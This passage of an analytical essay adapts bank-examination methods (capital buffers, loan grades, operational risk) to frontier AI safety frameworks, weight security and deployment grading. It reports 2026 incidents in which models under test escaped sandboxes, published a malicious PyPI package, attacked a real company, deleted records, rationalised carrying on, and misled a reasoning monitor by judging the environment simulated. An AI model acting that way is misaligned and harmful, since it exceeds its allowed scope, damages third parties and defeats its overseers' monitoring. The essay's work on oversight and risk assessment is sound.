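### Margins at other developers and in the EU code

Google DeepMind still refers to buffers. The April version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) names "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Below each one, the company sets an alert threshold, which should warn it if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The margin between the two corresponds to the growth term in the formula. Google DeepMind also tries to give its models suitable tools and enough computing power during tests, which should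 reduce the elicitation gap.

However, the framework does not specify the buffer's size. The February 2025 version tied the alert threshold to a set of tests. In the current version, the threshold may also draw on expert assessments and other information, which makes it more flexible but harder for an outsider to check. Google DeepMind can test more often or adjust the alert threshold if fast progress makes the buffer look inadequate. It can also update the threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Anthropic had a similar option in 2023, but it had to show that the gap was more than sixfold.

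The April version also added "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds for significant but less severe risks. OpenAI also has two levels, calling a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. The distance between High and Critical can work as a margin, because a developer that has built safeguards for the lower level has a head start on the higher one. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the changes, points out that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave no details of the capability tests and did not yet specify how the company would respond at Critical.

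The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more explicit about what a margin should contain. Developers can sign the voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, signatories define measurable levels of risk, based at least on what a model can do, and include at least one level that the model has not reached. They must add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for improvements after the assessment (the growth term in the formula) and for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities (the elicitation term).

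Under the code, signatories should also allow for the possibility that people will get around or disable safeguards. The formula has no term for this because it measures only capability. But the code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" for the risk, so two companies could comply with very different margins. Under a rule like that, a bank supervisor would have no minimum capital ratio to enforce, although examiners make similar judgments when they assess whether a bank's capital suits its risks.

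### What to measure it in

A bank can compare its loans with its equity because both are in dollars. A developer needs a common unit for a model's capability and the threshold, in which capability growth is reasonably predictable.

Effective compute meets the second requirement better than the first. It rises fairly steadily, and a sixfold increase means that the model performs as well as one trained with six times the baseline computing power. But a developer cannot tell from it how many times today's effective compute a model would need before it could help with a weapon. It also misses much of the improvement made after initial training. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic had no metric for improvements from fine-tuning, prompting and tools, so it measured them by elapsed time, using a period of six months.

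Benchmark scores are a closer measure of the abilities that matter. Anthropic's 2023 policy set one threshold at a 50% success rate on a list of tasks that a model would need to complete to copy itself and survive on its own. A score is easy to compare with such a threshold, but it cannot exceed 100%, so a model that scores 60% cannot double its result. A developer could also learn that its model was 10 percentage points below the threshold without knowing whether that gap would last a week or a year.

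The worked example uses time horizons because they have no such ceiling. Anthropic has come close to using them as a threshold. In 2025 it treated the ability to do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks as an early checkpoint on the way to automated AI research. Public models have since gone well past that range on METR's tests. But those tests consist largely of software tasks, and nobody knows what time horizon on them corresponds to being able to help a novice make a pathogen. A developer would therefore need a separate scale for each kind of danger.

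In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as a shared metric for the whole industry, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

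Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The developer gives the model a text and records the probability it assigned to each piece that actually came next. Then:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability of the correct piece. If a model gives every correct piece a probability of 10%, its perplexity is 10, as though it were always guessing between ten equally likely options. At 20% it would be 5, so lower is better. The average inside the formula is the model's cross-entropy loss, which Anthropic's 2023 policy gave as an example of how to track effective compute. OpenAI's proposal therefore returns to something close to the unit of the sixfold buffer.

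The advantage of perplexity is that every developer can calculate it on the same text without agreeing on which abilities are dangerous. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, so it can get much better at hacking or research without getting better at predicting text. A company at the agreed limit could keep improving its models this way and still appear to have the same safety margin.

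Kaplan's objection would be decisive if perplexity were the only limit, but OpenAI's idea was more modest. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes limits based only "partly" on perplexity. Bank supervisors hold large banks to a crude leverage ratio as well as risk-based ratios, because bankers have less room to argue about the leverage ratio. Perplexity could serve as a similarly crude check alongside tests of dangerous abilities, but could not replace them.

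### How well the margin does the job of capital

Capital lets a bank survive unexpected losses, and a safety margin similarly lets a developer survive mistakes about its own models. If the true elicitation gap in the worked example is 2, a third larger than the developer's estimate of 1.5, the model will be at 96 hours by the next test, still just below the 100-hour threshold. A supervisor could also require a minimum margin in advance, such as a factor of 2 (one doubling), although no regulator has such a rule. The hypothetical developer's margin of 1.39 would then be too low, and the developer would have to act now instead of waiting for a model to pass 100 hours.

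The safety margin also shrinks under stress, as bank capital does. A new prompting method or an unexpectedly successful training run reduces it immediately. But unlike the toy bank's equity, which covered the losses on its bad loans, a safety margin can't cover losses. If a model harms someone despite being below every threshold, perhaps because the developer overlooked a danger, a margin of a factor of 1.39 provides no money to compensate the victims.

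A profitable bank can add to its equity by keeping its earnings, but a developer's safety margin shrinks whenever it makes its models more capable, which is what its customers pay for and its investors expect. A company with mediocre models would have the widest margin in the industry without any effort at safety. This is partly fair, since a bank that keeps all its money in cash also has an excellent capital ratio, but the rating would be worst at the companies with the most to lose from slowing down.

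Rebuilding is the hardest condition to meet. Testing more often helps a developer notice the threshold in time, but it does not move the model further from it. The developer can widen the margin by slowing down. If it doubled the time its models took to improve, from 3.6 months to 7.2, the estimate at the next test would fall to 54 hours and the margin would rise from 1.7 months to 6.4. For some narrow dangers, it might also be able to leave the relevant knowledge out of the next model's training. That would not work for general abilities such as research or programming, because those abilities are the product.

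The developer can also raise the threshold. Raising it from 100 hours to 150 would increase the hypothetical developer's margin from 1.39 to 2.08, comfortably above the imaginary minimum, without any change to the model. This is sometimes the right choice, because a threshold is a guess about where danger begins. Anthropic decided in 2024 that its original threshold for autonomous abilities had been lower than it needed to be. But a bank cannot lower its own capital requirement, whereas Anthropic could always revise its policy, as Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, stresses in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A supervisor that scored margins would have to approve any change in the thresholds, or at least calculate each margin against both the old and new thresholds.

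The safety margin therefore serves much of the same purpose as a bank's capital, and it can be depleted in the same way. It can be measured only roughly, and a developer has to slow its progress to rebuild it. Even so, for catastrophic harm it is a better counterpart to bank capital than the developer's equity is, because it can prevent losses that no developer could pay for.

### After a model passes the threshold

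A bank with no equity left has failed, and its supervisor can close it. But a developer whose safety margin has run out may have a more valuable product than ever, and it can continue operating if its safeguards are strong enough to replace that margin as the buffer.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that after a few days of tests, the company could no longer rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had, making Astra the first model OpenAI had given this designation. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

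OpenAI spent the time in between strengthening its safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company slowed its scaling, partly because of an earlier security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. As of August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads could not resume because they did not yet meet the new security standard. With a wider margin, OpenAI could have done more of this work before the model's capabilities required it.

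Passing the threshold also changes what the developer has to prove. Below it, the developer can rely on an inability argument, a safety case that the model is not capable of the harm in question. This argument holds even if a user evades every filter or a thief copies the model, as long as the elicitation allowance was large enough. Above the threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards will stop people who are trying to get around them, and a single successful attempt may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

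Safeguards also cost money for as long as the model runs. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. A developer short of cash could save money by monitoring less, which would shrink its buffer even if its models' capabilities stayed the same.

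## Asset quality: the condition of deployed models and their safeguards

A developer that has run out of safety margin depends on its safeguards, so a supervisor would want to know whether they work before anyone attacks them. Bank examiners have a similar problem with loans, which can look healthy in the accounts while the borrower is running out of money. Examiners therefore read the loan files and grade loans by how likely the bank is to be repaid.

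### How examiners grade loans

US examiners use five grades for loans. A "pass" loan has no significant problem. A "special mention" loan has a potential weakness, such as out-of-date financial statements from the borrower, which could threaten repayment if the bank ignores it. A "substandard" loan has a well-defined weakness, and the bank may lose some money unless someone corrects it. A "doubtful" loan is highly unlikely to be repaid in full, although the size of the loss is still uncertain. A loan graded "loss" is worth so little that the bank should stop counting it as an asset, even if it might recover something later. Examiners add up the substandard, doubtful and loss loans, which they call classified loans, and compare the total with the bank's capital and reserves.

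A bank must also set money aside for the losses it expects. This reserve is its allowance. For a single loan:

expected loss = probability of default × share lost in a default × amount owed

Banks now estimate these losses over the whole life of each loan. A rule of thumb that US regulators published in 1993 gives an idea of the sizes involved: 15% of substandard loans and 50% of doubtful ones. Suppose examiners grade 2 of the toy bank's 90 in loans substandard and 1 doubtful:

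(15% × 2) + (50% × 1) = 0.8

Equity falls from 8 to 7.2 before the bank writes off any loans. If all 3 later prove worthless, equity falls by only another 2.2, to 5. It would have fallen to 5 without the grades too, but with them the bank's owners and examiners have some warning.

Individual grades don't show whether loans would go bad together. A bank whose borrowers all depend on the same factory is in more danger than one with equally good loans to unrelated businesses. Examiners also look for concentration by adding up loans that share a borrower, an industry or a region. Under US law, a national bank's unsecured loans to any one borrower generally can't exceed 15% of its capital, or about 1.2 for the toy bank.

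### Grades for models

The closest thing an AI developer has to a loan is a model in a particular use. The same model may be safe in a chat app with filters and dangerous in a test without them. Models used only inside the company also count, just as bank examiners count undrawn credit lines. These internal models may be the riskiest exposures, because they tend to be the newest. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes "Model 2", an unreleased Anthropic model that is somewhat more capable than the company's Claude Mythos 5 and has not been through the full set of pre-release tests.

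Outsiders can examine internally deployed models if the companies let them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside their companies.

A deployment is good if its safety case holds, just as a loan is good if the borrower will repay it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the arguments that safety cases typically use. Inability arguments hold that the model is not capable of causing harm, control arguments hold that safeguards would prevent harm even from a capable model, and alignment arguments hold that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

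No regulator or developer uses the grades below, which are an adaptation of the loan grades:

| Grade | Loan | Model in a given use |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | No significant weakness | The safety case is current, covers the actual use and has survived recent attempts by outsiders to break it |
| Special mention | Potential weakness | The evidence is old or incomplete, but nobody has found a failure |
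| Substandard | Well-defined weakness, some loss possible | Part of the safety case has failed or is in serious doubt, but what remains makes severe harm unlikely |
| Doubtful | Full repayment highly unlikely | The main argument has failed, and the remaining safeguards probably would not stop a determined attacker |
| Loss | Not worth keeping as an asset | No credible argument remains, and the developer should end this use |

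A model would move to special mention when its evaluation expires. The hypothetical developer's estimate of 72 hours covers only the three months until its next test. In the fourth month, the estimate is no longer evidence about the model's condition, even if the model is safe. Safeguards can also weaken while the model stays the same, because attackers find new methods, as Stelling and colleagues point out.

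A change of use can have the same effect. If the evidence covers only a chat app and a customer connects the model to their payment system, the developer has no safety case for what the model is now doing. Special mention might be enough for a small change, but a model that can now move money should probably drop to substandard until someone has tested it.

An unexplained incident would also make a model substandard, because the developer can't know what else the same cause affects. The model would keep that grade until someone, preferably outside the company, found the cause.

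When outside testers break a safeguard, the right grade depends on what stands behind it. Suppose a filter stops 95% of harmful requests, and a monitor catches 80% of the rest in time to prevent harm. The share that gets through is:

5% × 20% = 1%

If a tester finds a reliable way around the filter, the share rises to 20%. That might still be classified as substandard for requests to write spam, but it would be doubtful at best for requests to help with a biological weapon.

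The allowance for loan losses is much harder to copy. A bank can estimate expected losses from its records of similar loans, whereas a developer would have to estimate the probability and size of harms that have not happened. Developers have barely begun this work, and all twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A supervisor could instead require backup protection, such as a second safeguard already running behind any that testers have weakened.

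### Three deployments and one argument

Suppose the hypothetical developer has five deployments of its 27-hour model, and all five pass. Three of them, a chat app, a programming tool and an office assistant, rest on the same inability argument, that the model will stay below the 100-hour threshold until the next test. The company relies on monitoring for its internal research agents, and on filters and access limits for a biology service it offers to vetted customers.

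Then an outside tester with better tools shows that the elicitation allowance should have been 2.5, not 1.5. The estimate at the next test rises from 72 hours to 120, and the inability argument fails. The chat app, the programming tool and the office assistant all fall to doubtful on the same day, so 60% of the developer's deployments are now classified, although the model has not changed. The research agents and the biology service keep their grades because their safety cases already assumed a dangerous model.

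The effect of concentration is easy to calculate. Suppose any one argument has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If the three products rested on separate, unrelated arguments, the chance of losing all three in that year would be:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

With a shared argument it is 10%, a hundred times higher. The expected number of failures is 0.3 in both cases, so an allowance for average losses would not reflect the difference.

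Developers have good reason to share arguments, because an inability argument (that a model lacks a dangerous capability) covers every use of that model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its case about misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) through eight claims about a group of models that includes Mythos 5 and Model 2. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes, in which case the first claim could fail for several models at once.

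A limit like the 15% rule for borrowers would make little sense here, because a developer has only a few models and trains them in similar ways. But the developer could support each important deployment with a second argument for its safety. If the chat app in the example had filters good enough for a model above the threshold, the tester's discovery would have lowered the app's classification only to substandard.

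### What METR's reviews would tell an examiner

Anthropic's August report concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR reviewed that conclusion in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

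This resembles a loan to a borrower who is paying on time but whose file gives little reason to expect that to continue, so a classification of special mention seems about right. The reasoning is more worrying than the conclusion that risk is low, because Anthropic's low risk depends heavily on what its models cannot yet do. Those limits apply to all its deployments, and each more capable model weakens them.

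Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic redacted nothing, but it could have redacted any part or vetoed publication. A bank has no such veto over its examiners' findings. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's, but the reviewers had started under the older terms.

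The disagreement persisted even with more access. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. A supervisor who accepted a developer's own grades would have missed both points.

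### The testing incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, developers disclosed that models under test had broken into real organizations' systems. On July 21, OpenAI reported that several models had escaped from an isolated test environment, in an incident involving Hugging Face. The incident led to a Senate hearing, where METR's president described industry-wide patterns in such risks (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three more cases, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September.

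All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in hacking exercises from the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository most Python users install software from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

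The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case on August 4. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise, and in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

After these incidents, an examiner should grade different uses of the models separately. In the Anthropic and UK tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic's released models carry. The incidents therefore seriously weakened the alignment argument but provided much less evidence about the control argument. Anthropic found that the filters on its released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. Testing a model without safeguards on an open connection deserves a "loss" classification,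 and Anthropic should stop doing it. A public product with working filters might deserve only "special mention".

The checks also showed a problem with assuming that safeguards fail independently. Anthropic tried a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to the same conclusion. In the earlier calculation, the filter and the monitor together let only 1% through because the monitor caught 80% of whatever got past the filter. If whatever gets past the filter also misleads the monitor, the true figure could be close to 5%.

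Anthropic also revised its first explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. An examiner who accepted the July explanation would have restored the models' grades too early. Even the most reassuring outcome depended partly on chance. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realized its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript.

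Newer models look better, though not good enough to pass. In a recreated test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how concerning the 30% rate is, because the newer models took the action only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed the original problem.

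### What developers promise on paper

An examiner could also start by reading the developers' safety frameworks, as bank examiners read lending policies. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyze and treat risks, and how they govern the process. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

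That last figure is the most useful because it shows that companies could triple the median score by adopting practices already in use elsewhere in the industry. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the best existing practices would earn 75%. In risk analysis, a company that adopted all the best existing practices would still score only 39%, which suggests that the industry does not yet know how to analyze risk well.

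However, the study scores only whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. When Anthropic ranked first, it had already been running part of its operation without its bioweapon filters for months, apparently without knowing it. A supervisor could use framework scores to decide what to ask a company, but should not use them to grade its models.

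### How far a model resembles a loan

Bad loans hurt the lender first, so a bank has a reason to check its borrowers. When Mythos 5 uploaded its package, the organizations directly harmed had nothing to do with the test. A developer therefore has less reason than a bank to look for weak exposures, and more reason to grade itself generously.

A supervisor also shouldn't average the grades, because four safe products would not make up for a fifth that helps someone start a pandemic.

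Weak safeguards are also harder to detect than bad loans. A missed payment shows up in the bank's records within days. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, The Next Web reports. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so no one could have been alerted.

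Anthropic then had a model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Nobody seems to have come to harm, but Anthropic raised its assessment of February's risk from "very low" to "low" and said other similar problems were now more likely to exist.

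AI supervisors should not copy bank regulators here. The FFIEC's May proposal extends the focus on material financial risk to the composite rating. Weak risk management would not justify a 4 or worse unless it came with such risk or an observable deterioration in the bank's finances. That may be sensible for banks, whose losses usually become visible before they fail. At Anthropic, nothing observable deteriorated for eleven months, so a similar rule could have excused the gap until someone exploited it.

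Deliberate attacks can make up for some of the missing defaults. If testers make 200 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail, the true success rate is probably below:

3 ÷ 200 = 1.5%

The 3 comes from a standard approximation for 95% confidence when no attempt has succeeded. But a 1.5% success rate would still allow about 15 successes in 1,000 real attempts, and the calculation assumes that real attackers are no better than the testers. Ruling out a success rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success. The method works better for filters than for alignment, because a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test.

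It is also unclear what exactly the examiner would grade. A loan contract states how much the borrower owes and when, but *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims about loss of control are far too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather outside investigators produce and publish much more evidence than audit the claims companies make now.

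Cotra is probably right about alignment arguments, and a grade for one would be little more than an opinion. But several of the proposed triggers are questions of fact. An examiner can find out when a developer last tested a model, whether its filters run on every route into that model, and whether outsiders have broken them. The last check might take months, but checking every route would have revealed Anthropic's missing filters.

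Some downgrades would be easy to reverse, because a developer can sometimes fix a failed safeguard faster than a bank can repair all but a few bad loans. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview without its blocking filters for biology. This access had been possible for several weeks, but the company contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it.

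A failed inability argument is different, because the developer can't easily make the model less capable or erase what people have learned about getting more out of it. The developer has to build a control argument instead, or change what counts as dangerous. Anthropic recently changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" people trying to cause harm to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better. But banks have long kept weak loans off the problem list by easing the terms, and examiners look at whether the borrower can repay, not just whether the loan meets its new terms. A supervisor should therefore check grades, like margins, against both the old threshold and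 the new one.

Even a well-earned pass is valid only while the developer controls the model, because someone who stole the weights could run it without the filters or the monitor.

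## Security of model weights and its place among the components

A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and a thief who has them can run it for far less than it cost to train. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) compares the reported $78 million that OpenAI spent training GPT-4 with the cost of running a model of that kind, which was less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Besides the weights and computing power, a thief would need only the model's architecture, which the weights might reveal.

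### What a developer has to protect

Model weights are fairly easy to guard because they are large. A frontier model takes up terabytes, and few people who work with it need to copy the whole file. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed a limit on how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. If the limit were 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need 2.3 days to copy a two-terabyte model. At one megabyte a second, it would take more than three weeks, which gives security staff more time to notice.

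Training methods are harder to keep secret than model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that someone can pass on a valuable technique in a brief conversation or read it off a colleague's screen. Keeping such techniques from the most capable states could require isolated buildings and limits on travel and remote work. But a rival who learns a method still has to pay for the data and computing power to use it, whereas a stolen model is ready to run.

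Developers also have to protect their internal systems, because an intruder could alter a model during training instead of copying it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two newer dangers besides theft: the company's own models could hack their way out of its systems, and attackers could use AI models to break in.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, then estimated how feasible each method was for each class. Each security level (SL) describes the protection a developer needs against one class and all weaker ones.

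| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the same agencies |

Eight of the 38 attack methods were probably feasible only for the top two classes of attacker, so a developer could reach SL3 without defending against them. The experts mostly agreed about what weaker attackers could do, but agreed much less about what states could do.

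SL5 is still largely a plan. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach SL5.

### How well developers protect their weights

In February, Anthropic said its protections were meant to stop non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but not states or insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. These protections fall somewhat short of SL3, which covers insiders. Anthropic acknowledged that defending against the stronger attackers would take more investment than it had made.

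By April, Anthropic had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because Mythos was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had also begun two "moonshot" research projects, which its policy describes as seeking unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers.

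This was still not enough for the next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), explains that the company delayed training it from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic's policy recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry once models can replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. But Anthropic does not promise to follow that recommendation if its competitors don't.

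Outsiders have little information about how secure the labs are. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, could offer only a personal estimate, because nobody states this publicly.

### Leaks and intrusions

RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites leaks from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in 2024.

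Several 2026 incidents exposed material other than model weights. In March, Fortune (2026) found a draft announcement of Claude Mythos among documents that Anthropic had left in a publicly searchable data store. Anthropic also accidentally released the source code of its programming tool Claude Code, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release* (2026).

A more serious case involved Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users. The Next Web reported that members of a private Discord group had been using it regularly through a contractor's systems, apparently with help from someone who worked there. Tom's Hardware traced the access to a breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers, and that breach to an earlier one at LiteLLM. Anthropic found no evidence that the intruders had reached its core systems.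 Because they were using a model that ran on someone else's computers, Anthropic could still cut them off, which it could not have done if they had a copy of the weights.

A competitor can also acquire some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, it sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. US agencies warned in September that six Chinese AI companies had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Better protection of the weights would not prevent this, because distillation works through ordinary access to the model. An examiner should therefore consider distillation along with the safeguards on deployed models.

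A lack of public reports of stolen weights would offer little reassurance. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Three places to put security

The security of model weights could count toward asset quality. A secured loan is worth less to a bank if the bank's claim on the collateral is defective, even if the borrower pays on time. Similarly, a model is worth less to its developer if the developer might lose exclusive control of it.

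But each asset grade applies to one model in one use, while weak security affects many uses at once. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights. At launch, only vetted partners could use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was public and had extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. An examiner might reasonably give the two products different grades, even though stealing the weights of either would give a thief the same model.

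The case for treating security as capital is that a developer falls back on it when something else fails. If a model turns out to be more dangerous than its tests suggested, the developer can withdraw it, provided nobody else has a copy. However, the toy bank still had 5 of its 8 in equity after a loss of 3, while a single theft can leave a developer with no control over the stolen copy. The developer can fix the weakness the thief used, but it can't get the copy back. It may not even know about the theft, because its own copy of the weights is still in place.

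Banks would call weak security an operational risk, meaning the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. CAMELS has no component for operational risk. Examiners consider it mainly under management and review a bank's information systems separately. International rules also require banks to hold some capital against operational losses. Operational risk is the most accurate of the three descriptions. Anthropic attributed the July testing incidents partly to "a failure of operational security".

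Banks' approach to operational risk is harder to apply to model weights. A capital charge makes sense for card fraud because the losses recur and the bank bears many of them. After a theft of weights, the developer could keep selling its model while others suffered the harm. A management score tied to material financial risk, as the FFIEC proposed, might not reflect the theft either. A policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) avoids this problem by classifying the unauthorized removal of weights as a critical safety incident in itself.

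### Security as a cap on other scores

The difficulty with all three options is that a thief copies the weights and the developer still has the originals. The thief can run the copy without safeguards and can also train it further so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

Suppose a group that wants help with a weapon has a 1% chance of getting past a developer's safeguards and a separate 5% chance of obtaining the weights. The chance that at least one route works is:

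1 − (0.99 × 0.95) = 5.95%

If the developer makes its safeguards ten times better, the group's chance falls only to:

1 − (0.999 × 0.95) = 5.1%

Even perfect safeguards would leave the risk at 5%. Averaging the two scores would hide this, because a developer that scored 1 for safeguards and 5 for security would get a 3, although its excellent safeguards do almost nothing about the larger danger. A supervisor could instead require that the safeguards score be no better than the security score, so that this developer would get a 5 for both. No regulator has such a rule.

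A safety margin survives theft better than safeguards do. The hypothetical developer's model has an estimated time horizon of 40.5 hours after the elicitation allowance, so a stolen copy would at first be well below the 100-hour threshold. But a thief who could improve it as fast as the industry improves its own models, doubling its time horizon every 3.6 months, would reach the threshold in 4.7 months. At half that speed it would take 9.4 months. If the developer strengthened the safeguards on its own version in the meantime, the stolen copy would be unaffected. An examiner should therefore recalculate the margin assuming the model has been stolen, and count only what would remain after the thief had spent some time improving it.

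The cap should also depend on who could do serious harm with the model. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders for models that might help amateurs make known biological weapons. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards for almost any request) was more likely to cause this than theft. The argument is reasonable for amateurs but much weaker for a model that a state would want to steal.

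Security would therefore be adequate if it could stop the strongest attackers likely to misuse the model, and the cap would apply only if it could not. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, similarly requires developers to name the attackers their security should stop, taking the model's capabilities into account. Based on Anthropic's own description of its security in February, an examiner could give its filters full credit against most criminals but little credit against a hostile state.

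### One judgment that outweighs the rest

The cap would make a developer's rating depend heavily on something very hard to verify. A company with excellent safeguards could get a poor score because an examiner guessed that a foreign intelligence service could break in, and neither the company nor the examiner could prove the guess right or wrong. An overly generous guess would be worse, since it would leave the other scores looking sound when they were not.

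Developers don't always provide the information an examiner would need. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about its testing incidents, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach. A supervisor could compel an answer, but the company might not know whether an intruder was already inside its network.

This is a serious objection, but averaging would not make the judgment more accurate. It would reduce the effect of mistakes on the overall rating, but it would also reduce the effect of a correct finding that anyone could steal the weights.

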